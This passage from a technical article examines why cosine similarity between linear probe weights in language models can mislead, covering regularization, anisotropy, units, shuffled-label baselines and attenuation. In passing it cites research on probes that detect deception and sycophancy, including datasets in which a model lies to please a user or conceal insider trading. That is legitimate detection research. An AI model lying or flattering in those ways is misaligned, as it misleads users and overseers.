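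Another experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shows that the resulting cosines can be misleading. For horses, they collected 50 images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these from ordinary images without a horse, so it never received a picture of a horse. Across the 148 concepts, such probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, presumably because they had learned to recognize typical surroundings and similar-looking things.

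The average cosine between the two probes for a concept was 0.62, while the highest value listed for two different concepts, countertop and toilet, was 0.54. A probe trained without any examples of a concept was therefore, on average, more similar to that concept's real probe than the probes for any two listed concepts were to each other. The setup produces some of this similarity, since the researchers selected the false positives for their high scores on the first probe and used the same ordinary images for both probes. Even so, a high cosine here shows that the two probes rely on similar cues, which need not be the concept itself.

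### Nearly redundant dimensions

With enough data, the training activations span every dimension, so no direction is completely free. Some directions can still be nearly free, which causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose the third number in the tense example is almost a copy of the second. Adding 10u to the weights now changes the scores only slightly, so chance details of the sample determine how much of u the best fit contains.

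The sampling error of the weights in a given direction is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction. In Haufe and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the within-class variance is 1.11 in one direction and 0.06 in the perpendicular direction, so the error is about 4.4 times as large in the second. The probe relies most on this second direction, so the part of the weight vector that cancels the most noise is also the hardest to estimate.

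### How the penalty changes the direction

Regularization limits this error, but it also moves the weights in a systematic way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a family of weight vectors that makes the effect easy to follow:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix, so the formula adds λ to the variance of every number before inverting the covariance. If λ is 0 and Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ is the linear discriminant. If λ is very large, the added term is much larger than Σ_W and w_λ points along δ.

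Between these ends, the effect of λ depends on the variance along each principal axis of the covariance. The discriminant divides the part of δ along an axis by the variance v on that axis, and the family divides it by v + λ. In the two-dimensional example, the variances are 1.11 and 0.06, so the discriminant amplifies the low-variance part of δ about 20 times as much as the other part. With λ = 1, the divisors are 2.11 and 1.06, and the ratio drops to about 2.

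When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the training activations do not vary within a class along some directions. In those directions v is 0, so Σ_W has no inverse. As λ shrinks, 1/(v + λ) grows without limit there and stays finite in all other directions, so the direction of w_λ approaches that of the part of δ that lies along the directions without within-class variation. In the original tense data, both classes vary only along (1, 1), and the part of δ = (2, 0) perpendicular to this is (1, −1).

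Sadeghi and Becker stress that this limit differs from the discriminant. The limit gives all training examples of a class exactly the same score, but this apparent noise cancellation may occur only because the sample is too small to contain the noise. New examples will usually vary in directions where the training examples did not.

The two-dimensional example shows how λ can affect a comparison. The original probe has weights (1, 2) when λ is 0. One partner probe detects the same concept in stories with a different distractor, and the other detects a different concept in the original stories. The table gives the original probe's cosine with each partner when all the probes use the same λ, and the original probe's error rate on its own data.

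| λ | Original probe's weights | Error rate | Cosine, same concept | Cosine, different concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1.0% | −0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 2.3% | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 5.4% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Infinity | (1, 0) | 6.9% | 1 | 0 |

With λ = 0.15, a researcher who trusts the cosine would conclude that two probes for one concept detect unrelated things and that probes for two concepts detect nearly the same thing. With λ = 1, they would conclude the opposite, which is correct. The two cosines are equal at a λ of about 0.46. The model is the same in every row, and every probe is fairly accurate.

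A strong penalty does well in the table because the cosine between mean differences happens to give the right answer in this example, where the mean differences are perpendicular for the two concepts and identical for the single concept. That cosine may give the wrong answer on real data.

Researchers also often choose λ separately for each probe, using the value that classifies held-out examples best. If this gave λ = 0 for one probe and λ = 1 for another, the two would have a cosine of 0.66 even if they were fitted to the same concept on the same stories. Values of λ are hard to compare between models, too. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Unless the activations are standardized first, a λ of 10 would be an extremely strong penalty in the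 Llama model and almost no penalty in the Gemma model.

Sadeghi and Becker computed the family for three models and two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review, always with fewer examples than dimensions. The probes did best on new examples when λ was near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. At the probe end of the family, where λ is small, the weights had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ. Changing λ can therefore turn a probe by 63 to 76 degrees even when the model, the texts and the labels stay the same.

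Accuracy doesn't determine λ precisely either. When the probes and the steering experiments used matching texts, the AUROC for truthfulness in the Llama model stayed within one standard error of its best value as λ increased from τ to 3τ.

### How logistic regression compares with the family

With a very strong penalty, the logistic regression weights point along δ, as the family's do. The penalty forces all weights close to zero, so with classes of equal size the probe assigns every example a probability near one half. Each example's activation then contributes to the weights with a coefficient of about the same size, positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones, and these contributions sum to a vector along δ.

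Logistic regression and the discriminant diverge as the penalty weakens. Examples that logistic regression already classifies with confidence have less effect on its fit, while all examples count equally in the discriminant's covariance. On separable data, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. With the extra past-tense sentence at (4, 3), that direction is (2, −1), while the discriminant with λ = 0 gives (6, −5). Both directions separate the five sentences perfectly, but they are 13 degrees apart.

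The fitted direction also depends on what the penalty applies to. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi study penalties on the probe's scores instead of its weights, such as label smoothing, which trains a classifier toward probabilities slightly short of 0 and 1. This kind of penalty discourages very high scores, so training gathers the scores around a finite target. They prove that for normally distributed data, the fitted weights then point exactly in the discriminant direction, whatever the strength of the penalty. The proof relies on treating each example separately, which is impossible when the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector. Two researchers who both report "regularized logistic regression" could therefore be estimating different directions, even with unlimited data.

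### How stable fitted weights are in practice

The simplest check is to fit the same probe repeatedly on different parts of the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for their 150 probes of step-by-step reasoning. They divided the questions for each task into five folds and trained five versions of every probe, leaving out a different fold each time. For each probe, they then took the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions. The median of these values was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. For the difference of means, it was 0.99 in both models.

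A cosine of 0.82 may sound reassuring, but any two versions share three quarters of their training data. Suppose that a weight vector consists of a stable part and noise, that every training example contributes equally to the noise, and that r is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the stable part. The expected cosine between two versions is then about

(1 + 0.75r) / (1 + r)

Even if the weights were almost pure noise, this cosine would be 0.75. A cosine of 0.82 implies that r is about 2.6, so two probes with no training examples in common would have a cosine of 1/(1 + r), or 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Qwen and 0.96 for the difference of means. These figures are rough, and a little low because they start from the least similar pair, but they suggest that two of these probes could have a low cosine simply because their training questions differed.

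By Mehrafarin and Konstas's counts, even the Llama task with the least data had more than 4,500 training activations after balancing, compared with 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of examples is not the obvious cause. But these activations came from only 146 questions, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

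If a researcher fits a truth probe and a belief probe on the same stories about Anna, and the two labels agree in 90% of them, most of the sampling noise will shift both weight vectors in the same direction. This raises their cosine similarity. Fitting the probes on separate stories removes the shared noise and lowers the cosine.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured how much stability a well-chosen penalty adds. They fitted probes at every layer of three models on six datasets of labeled sentences, covering topics such as sarcasm and factual truth. This gave 768 layers across 18 model-dataset combinations. At each layer they fitted the probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time. They averaged the absolute cosines between the 20 weight vectors, then averaged over layers. The median across the 18 combinations was 0.90 when they chose λ on held-out examples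 and 0.81 when they used a fixed, weak penalty.

The difference of means was more stable than either on average, but less accurate. Across six models, its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than that of the probes with tuned λ. At the most stable layer of each combination, the median score for both methods rounded to 1.00. Gao and colleagues show that fitted weights can be highly reproducible in favorable conditions. But two samples that each keep 80% of the same data overlap heavily, as the folds do, which makes agreement easier.

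Wenkmann and Garreau studied probes that distinguish examples of a concept from N random examples, a common design for image models. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the fitted weights falls in proportion to 1/N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tables showed the same pattern.

In Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem, the concept examples are fixed and only the random examples change. The limit that the weights converge to therefore still depends on the concept examples, and a typical concept in one widely used image collection has only about 50. They also cite a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that probes for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are trained on different datasets. A larger sample from one dataset gives a more precise estimate of that dataset's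 limit, but it does not bring the limits for two datasets closer together.

Changing the estimation method also tests how many different directions can pass for the same concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built five probes each for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama 3.1 8B. Two used the difference of means and three used logistic regression. The probes also differed in whether they read only the last token, averaged over all tokens, or learned which tokens to emphasize. Bajwa and Poesio compared the five directions by cosine and treated values well below 1 as a sign that the methods had found different directions.

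For deception, all five probes performed well on new examples of the kind they were trained on, with AUROCs between 0.948 and 1.000. Two of the logistic regressions, one reading the last token and one averaging over tokens, reached 0.996 and 1.000. The same two scored 0.818 and 0.974 on scenarios in which an AI has a reason to lie, and 0.554 and 0.706 on role-playing dialogues, so their similar results on familiar data did not predict how much they would differ elsewhere. Part of the difference arises because their different use of tokens gave them slightly different activations to read. Bajwa and Poesio would be justified in calling such directions different, but all five were trained to detect the same behavior.

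### Perpendicular probes for one concept

A researcher can even construct probes for one concept whose weight vectors have a cosine similarity of exactly 0. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. The researcher fits a probe, removes the component along its weight vector from every activation, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the later probes can still be accurate if the activations contain enough information about the concept.

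In one round on the two-dimensional example, the first probe has weights (1, 2) and an error rate of about 1%. Removing that direction leaves only (2, −1), so the second probe must use that direction. The class averages still differ by 6 in the second probe's score, and the standard deviation within a class is 2.33, so its error rate is about 10%. The two probes are perpendicular even though they detect the same concept in the same data.

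The second probe works because the first probe's weights are only partly aligned with δ. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.45 with δ leaves 89% of δ's length. At a cosine of 0.30, the median between weights and pattern in Mehrafarin and Konstas's Llama probes, 95% would remain. One round of projection may therefore remove little of the shift that the concept produces, even though it removes everything the first probe used.

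*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applies the procedure to the concept of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Its datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as cases in which the model lies, for example to please a user or conceal insider trading. The researchers trained each probe on all these domains, then removed its direction before training the next. The first five directions were all accurate across the domains, with the accuracy of the first ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

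These five weight vectors have a cosine of 0 with one another by construction. If five research groups had each published one, comparing the weights would have suggested five unrelated representations, even though every probe separates true from false in the same datasets.

The five directions could have two explanations. The model may encode truth in several features that vary independently. Or it may encode truth once, in a shift of the activations that several perpendicular filters can detect because each cancels different noise, as in the two-dimensional example. The angles are the same in both cases. After removing the directions that several domains share, the researchers also found directions that are accurate in one domain and near chance in the others. The evidence that these directions are specialized is that they fail on other domains, which a cosine between weight vectors does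 not measure.

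## How does uneven variance across activation dimensions change the cosine?

The weight a probe puts on a dimension depends partly on how much the activations vary along it. In language models this variance is very uneven, which researchers call anisotropy. They also use the word for a large offset from zero that all of a model's activations share. The offset is better known, but uneven variance causes more trouble when comparing probes.

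### Two meanings of anisotropy

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced such values to a handful of dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Two activations that share such a large value in the same dimension are nearly parallel, whatever texts they come from.

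Timkey and van Schijndel also distinguished two ways in which one dimension can distort cosines. If it is large but constant, it pushes all cosines toward 1. If it averages zero but varies widely, it leaves the average cosine near 0 but largely determines which pairs look similar. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had both effects. After they removed it, the new cosines between activations explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones.

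Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the offset and the unevenness of the variance separately in 21 open models. They measured the offset as the average cosine between random activations, and the unevenness by counting how many principal components are needed to account for 98% of the variance.

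| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Directions holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have 4,096 dimensions and the same average cosine, but nearly all of Qwen3-8B's variance lies in a plane, while OPT-6.7B's extends over most of the space. The average cosine is therefore almost useless for judging how evenly the variance is spread.

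### Why the offset leaves the weights alone

Suppose we add the same vector c to every activation. Both class means move by c, so their difference δ stays the same, and so do the covariances. A probe can keep its weights and change only its constant, because

w·(x + c) + (b − w·c) = w·x + b

Subtracting the average activation removes the offset from raw activations too. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160m, a small model, this reduced the average cosine between the centers of groups of similar activations from 0.362 to 0.002.

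We therefore can't use the cosines between raw activations to judge whether a cosine between probes is high. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracts each model's average cosine before comparing languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) finds average cosines of at least 0.74 in every layer of CodeLlama, and subtracts the average activation instead. These corrections make sense for raw activations, but it would be a mistake to subtract 0.90 from the cosine between two probes' weights.

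If a probe has no constant term, its weights have to compensate for any nonzero average activation. Some software penalizes the constant along with the weights, which has a similar effect. Subtracting the average activation before fitting avoids both problems.

### How a dimension that barely varies can dominate

Uneven variance affects the weights. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated dimensions, with within-class standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. When Anna believes a claim, the first dimension is 5 higher on average and the second does not change, so the ideal weights point along (1, 0).

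The discriminant divides each number's difference in means by that number's variance, so the first number gets a weight of 5/100, or 0.05. With 100 stories per class, the measured difference in the second number will typically be about 0.014 in either direction by chance. Dividing this by a variance of 0.01 gives a weight of about 1.4, which is 28 times the weight on the first number, even though only the first number carries information about the class.

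This useless weight barely affects accuracy, because the number it multiplies hardly varies, but it largely determines the cosine. If two researchers fit the probe on separate samples, the cosine between their weights will usually be close to 1 if the two chance differences have the same sign, and close to −1 if they have opposite signs.

A penalty largely solves this problem. Adding λ = 1 to both variances shrinks the useless second weight by a factor of 101, to about 0.014, and leaves the useful one near 0.05. However, the penalty would shrink the second weight by the same factor if its dimension carried real information.

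Low-variance directions can carry a lot of information in real models. Holmström and colleagues fitted penalized logistic regression probes to predict which of ten languages an activation came from, using layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 where two directions hold 98% of the variance. Probes restricted to those two directions did no better than chance, while probes restricted to the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate.

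An existing measure of how much languages share a representation failed for this reason. It keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance, then calculates the percentage of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Qwen3-8B scored 90% because the measure had discarded the directions that distinguish languages, so the score is not good evidence that the model treats them alike. Holmström and colleagues found the opposite failure in XGLM-4.5B, which scored only 3% although it was fairly good at applying training in English to other languages.

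Preprocessing the activations differently can also change which directions have low variance. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) found that a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank, which ranges from 1 when one direction has all the variance to 1,024 when all directions have equal variance, was 1.06. The cause was massive activations, in which a few numbers take enormous values. When Wang divided each token's activation by its overall size, the effective rank rose to 309 and the top direction's share of the variance fell to 5.8%. The same step changed almost nothing at the last layer, where the model had already normalized its activations.

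Wang did not fit probes for this comparison. But the discriminant and penalized logistic regression both depend on the variances, so if two researchers study the same layer and only one applies this step, they should expect different weights.

### The cosine depends on the units

The angle between two probes' weights depends on the units of the activations, even if both probes are fitted perfectly. The earlier example, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), becomes more extreme if we rescale the first activation by a factor of 10 and adjust its weight to compensate.

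| Change to the first number | Equivalent weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| Divide by 10 | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Multiply by 10 | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |

Each score is the same in all three rows, but the usual reading of the cosine would be two unrelated concepts in the first row, one concept in the second, and a concept and its opposite in the third.

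Larger probes have the same problem. If two weight vectors have the same sign in at least one dimension and opposite signs in at least one other, rescaling the dimensions can produce any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Two probes with thousands of weights almost always meet this condition.

Rotating the activations and the weights together doesn't change the cosine, because it preserves all dot products and lengths. The penalty on large weights depends only on the length of the weight vector, so fitting a penalized probe to the rotated activations gives the original weights, rotated in the same way.

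Park and colleagues showed that a language model can make the same predictions with different coordinates for its final layer. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested how much changing the coordinates can change cosines in two small image classifiers. Cain applied an invertible linear transformation to the activations before the last layer and undid it in that layer's weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other.

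The cosine between probes is unreliable even in a language model's original coordinates. The two probes for Anna's belief that pointed 127 degrees apart used the same units, and differed only because their stories contained different distractors. There is still a case for preferring the original coordinates, because most current models divide each activation by its overall size before each step of processing. Rescaling one number would change that size, and adjusting the later weights could not fully undo the effect, so the original units are less arbitrary than they would otherwise be.

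### What standardizing does

Standardizing the activations (subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) reduces the effect that the barely varying dimension has on the cosine. In standardized units, the useful weight in that example is 0.5 and the useless one is about 0.14, so probes from two separate samples would typically have a cosine of around 0.9.

But the choice to standardize changes the cosine. Suppose the same two activation dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, give a truth probe the raw weights (0.05, 5) and a belief probe the raw weights (−0.05, 5). Their cosine is 0.9998. In standardized units, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is 0. A researcher who fits on standardized activations and then converts the weights back to raw units could report either figure for the same pair of probes.

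Standardizing each dataset separately can also lower the cosine between probes that encode the same rule. Suppose a truth probe and a belief probe have identical raw weights, (1, 1). If the standard deviations are (1, 1) in the truth data and (10, 1) in the belief data, the standardized weights are (1, 1) and (10, 1), and their cosine is 0.77. To compare the weights in common units, researchers need to use the same scaling factors for both probes.

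Standardizing also ignores correlations, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two activation dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Standardizing doesn't change their scale, so probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) still have a cosine of 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees to align them with the directions of greatest and least variance, and then standardize, the cosine between the same probes becomes 0.9. Standardizing along these axes is a form of whitening.

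Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing activations made their cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity, which supports standardizing when we compare words. For probe weights, we have no comparable set of human judgments to help us decide which units are best.

### Arbitrary cosines in recommender systems

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) contains a proof about recommender systems that is often cited against cosine similarity in general. These systems commonly learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. People then use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure the items' similarity. The paper proves that one common training method makes these cosines arbitrary.

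The method takes a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, and learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of B are the item vectors. Training also penalizes large entries in ABᵀ. We can multiply each column of A by its own nonzero number and divide the matching column of B by the same number without changing ABᵀ, so the predictions and the penalty stay the same. But this changes the units of the item vectors, so their cosines change just as in the two-number example.

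If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0. Steck and colleagues call this result "bizarre" because every item would then be similar only to itself.

A second training method penalizes XA and B separately. Its solution can vary only by rotation, which doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues do not settle whether they are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three scalings of the first method's solution produced very different patterns of cosines, and the second method produced another.

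A probe also predicts from a dot product, so rescaling affects its weights in the same way. A recommender learns both sets of vectors, whereas a probe learns only w, because the language model has already produced the activations. With the activations fixed and a penalty on w, the best weights are unique, so the theorem does not show that fitting a probe leaves the scaling undetermined. But the researcher's choice of units before fitting is arbitrary, so the cosine between these unique weights can still be misleading.

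Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but blames the training method rather than the cosine. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, the coordinates can't be rescaled freely, because rescaling would change those lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. This remedy does little for probes, because even if we require a probe's weights to have length 1, changing the units of the activations before fitting the probe can still give a different unit-length vector.

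### Arbitrary cosines between label vectors

A different kind of freedom affects the vectors that a language model uses to choose the next token. The model has one vector, uᵢ, for each possible token i. It takes the dot product of each vector with the final activation h and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of token i is e^(uᵢ·h) divided by the sum of e^(uⱼ·h) over all tokens j.

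*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that the cosine between two of these vectors gives no information about the probabilities. Adding the same vector v to every token's vector u multiplies every term by e^(v·h), which cancels in the division, so every probability stays the same but the cosine can change. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to both gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−2, 1) instead gives (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), with a cosine of 1.

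Subtracting the average of all the label vectors removes this freedom. But Nielsen shows that two labels whose vectors have a low cosine can still both have a high probability for the same inputs.

This proof applies to a single probe that uses softmax to choose among several classes, because its predictions determine only the differences between the classes' weights. Theodoridis and colleagues compared a difference of this kind for their count probes. The proof does not apply to two separately fitted logistic regression probes. Each makes its own yes-or-no decision, so adding a vector to both sets of weights would change their scores.

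An extended version of the work, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), also covers classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. The cosine is more informative for these classifiers, because the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels the classifier can produce. For softmax classifiers, the cosines between differences of label vectors determine which rankings of the labels are possible.

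With only two probes, the favorable result is very weak evidence, because every combination of yes and no is possible for some activation unless the probes' weights point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions. Even if a truth probe and a belief probe have a cosine of 0.98, they would classify a claim as false but believed by Anna for some activations. The cosine cannot show whether the model ever produces such activations when it reads a story.

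## What cosine would chance and sampling noise produce?

Suppose a truth probe and a belief probe have a cosine of 0.05. To interpret this number, we need to know what cosine to expect between unrelated probes and between two probes for the same concept. Unrelated probes usually have a cosine close to 0, although uneven variance can make it several times larger. Two probes for the same concept often have a cosine far below 1, because researchers fit each probe to a limited sample.

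### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. This coordinate's distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Because the mean is 0, this average is the variance of the cosine.

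The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, this is 1/64, or 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.031 of zero. The expected cosine is 0 and its average absolute value is about 0.8/√d, although *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls 1/√d the expected cosine.

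Unrelated noise vectors also tend to have a cosine near zero, so such a value cannot by itself show that a model distinguishes two concepts. Sturgeon and colleagues cited a cosine of −0.003 as evidence that a persona's endorsement is distinct from truth. In any model with fewer than about 50,000 dimensions, two random vectors would usually have a cosine further from zero than that. The value supports their conclusion only if refitting each direction on a new sample would give much the same result.

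A cosine can be small and still be far outside the range expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, yet the vectors are 84 degrees apart, and only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Azizian and colleagues' cutoff for near-orthogonality, 0.5, would be 32 standard deviations from zero. When researchers compare many probes, some pairs will have unusually large cosines by chance. Among the 536,130 pairs of 1,036 random vectors, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.08.

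### Uneven variance raises the floor

The value 1/√d assumes that random vectors are equally likely to point anywhere. Let a and b instead be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix M. The average of (a·b)² is then tr(M²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of each vector averages tr(M). Dividing the typical dot product by the typical lengths gives

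standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √tr(M²) / tr(M)

If M has equal variance in all directions, the standard deviation of the cosine is again 1/√d. Otherwise the cosine behaves as if the space had fewer dimensions. This smaller number, the effective dimension, is tr(M)²/tr(M²). An effective dimension of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, even if the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

M is the covariance of the vectors we compare, which can differ from the covariance of the activations. If a concept has no effect on the activations, the measured difference of means δ contains only sampling noise, and its covariance is proportional to Σ_W. The discriminant multiplies δ by the inverse of Σ_W, so the noise in its weights has a covariance proportional to that inverse. Suppose 4,095 of 4,096 directions have a within-class variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 400 or 1/400. The table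 gives the standard deviation of the cosine between two vectors of pure noise.

| Vectors compared | Last direction has variance 400 | Last direction has variance 1/400 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| Discriminant weights | 0.016 | 0.090 |

In the first column, a single direction with 9% of the total variance reduces the effective dimension for differences of means from 4,096 to 123. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable between two differences of means, but very unlikely between discriminant weights from the same activations.

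With a penalty λ, the noise in the weights along a direction with variance v is proportional to v/(v + λ)², which is largest when v equals λ. The floor therefore also depends on the penalty. The approximation fails if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, as Wang found at the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B. Most cosines between differences of means that contain only noise would then be close to 1 or −1.

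### Why shuffled labels make a better baseline

Researchers rarely know M well, especially when they have fewer examples than dimensions. They can avoid the formula by shuffling labels. For a truth probe and a belief probe, the procedure is:

1. Reassign the truth labels to the stories at random and refit the truth probe, with the same preprocessing and penalty as before.
2. Do the same for the belief probe, using a separate shuffle.
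3. Compute the cosine between the two new weight vectors.
4. Repeat this many times and check where the real cosine falls among the results.

Probes refitted to shuffled labels detect nothing, but unlike random vectors, their weights still reflect the uneven variance, the sample size, the penalty and the units. All activations from the same story should receive the same shuffled label, because related activations do not average out as independent ones would. For matched pairs, the researcher should shuffle labels within each pair.

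Shuffling the two sets of labels separately destroys any agreement between them, so it leaves out the noise that probes share from being fitted to the same stories. Suppose each label is positive in half the stories and the two agree in 90% of them, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If we shuffle the labels together, keeping each story's pair intact, the two differences of means will have a cosine of about 0.8 even though they contain only noise. Someone comparing that cosine only with the random-vector floor would mistake it for strong evidence of a shared representation. In a crossed design, where every combination of the two labels is equally common, the labels agree half the time and the expected cosine is 0. A comparison class shared by both concepts also raises the baseline, to about 0.5.

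Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of baseline in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They studied search models that turn each passage into a vector and often rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. They compared the direction of the average shift from human-written to machine-written text with that of the average shift from irrelevant to relevant text. The observed cosines exceeded 0.11, which is three standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors in 768 dimensions. They treat this threshold only as an idealized reference because the vectors in such models are anisotropic. They also recomputed the cosines after randomly reversing the sign of each human-to-machine shift, which is equivalent to swapping labels within pairs. The observed alignment exceeded this baseline too.

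The shuffled analysis should repeat every choice the researcher made with the real labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) looked for a truth direction in a small Qwen model using 45 pairs of sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and reported the layer with the highest AUROC. With labels swapped at random and the search over layers repeated, the best AUROC averaged 0.588, well above 0.5. None of the 200 shuffles reached the real value of 0.938. Someone who reports the layer where two probes have the lowest cosine should also find the lowest cosine across layers in each shuffle.

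Swapping labels within pairs works as a baseline for AUROC here, but it would not work for a cosine. Vicidomini uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations are largest overall. Swapping the labels in a pair only reverses that pair's difference, so the direction stays the same up to its sign, and the cosine between two such directions would have the same size after every shuffle. The difference of means does change, because reversing some of the differences changes their average.

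### How sampling noise lowers the cosine

Suppose that unlimited data would give directions a and b for two concepts, each of length 1, with cosine c. The estimates from limited samples are a + e and b + f, where e and f are independent noise. In a space with many effective dimensions, e and f are almost perpendicular to a, to b and to each other, so the dot product of the estimates is still about c. But the noise makes both estimates longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths, so the measured cosine tends to be closer to zero than c.

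The agreement between two independent estimates of a shows how much longer. As in the calculation for the probes of step-by-step reasoning, it depends only on the relative size of the noise:

r_A = 1/(1 + |e|²)

The same holds for b, with agreement r_B. The estimates therefore have lengths of 1/√r_A and 1/√r_B, and dividing c by these lengths gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

This is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between imperfect measurements. If r is 0.43 for both concepts, a true cosine of 0.70 appears as 0.30. Two probes for the same concept would have a cosine of only 0.43, which counts as near-orthogonal under Azizian and colleagues' cutoff.

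Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_A r_B) gives an estimate of the true cosine. The estimate is unreliable when r is small, because the division also magnifies chance variation. If r is 0.1 for both concepts, a standard deviation of 0.016 in the observed cosine becomes 0.16 in the corrected one. The formula also assumes that the noise in the two directions is independent, so the researcher should estimate the truth direction from one half of the stories and the belief direction from the other.

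### From half the data to all of it

Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they measure r by splitting it in half, estimating the direction from each half and taking the cosine. This split-half agreement describes a direction from half the data, whereas the direction they actually use comes from all of it. Doubling the sample halves the squared length of the noise. Since |e|² = 1/r − 1, the agreement for the full sample is

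r_full = 1/(1 + (1/r − 1)/2) = 2r/(1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For a sample k times as large, it becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Leaving out this step can lead a researcher to conclude that two distinct concepts are the same. Suppose probes fitted on two halves of the data agree at 0.43 for each concept, so that the full-sample agreement is 0.60. If the true cosine between the concepts is 0.70, the full-sample directions will have a cosine of about 0.42. Dividing by 0.60 recovers 0.70, but dividing by 0.43 gives 0.98.

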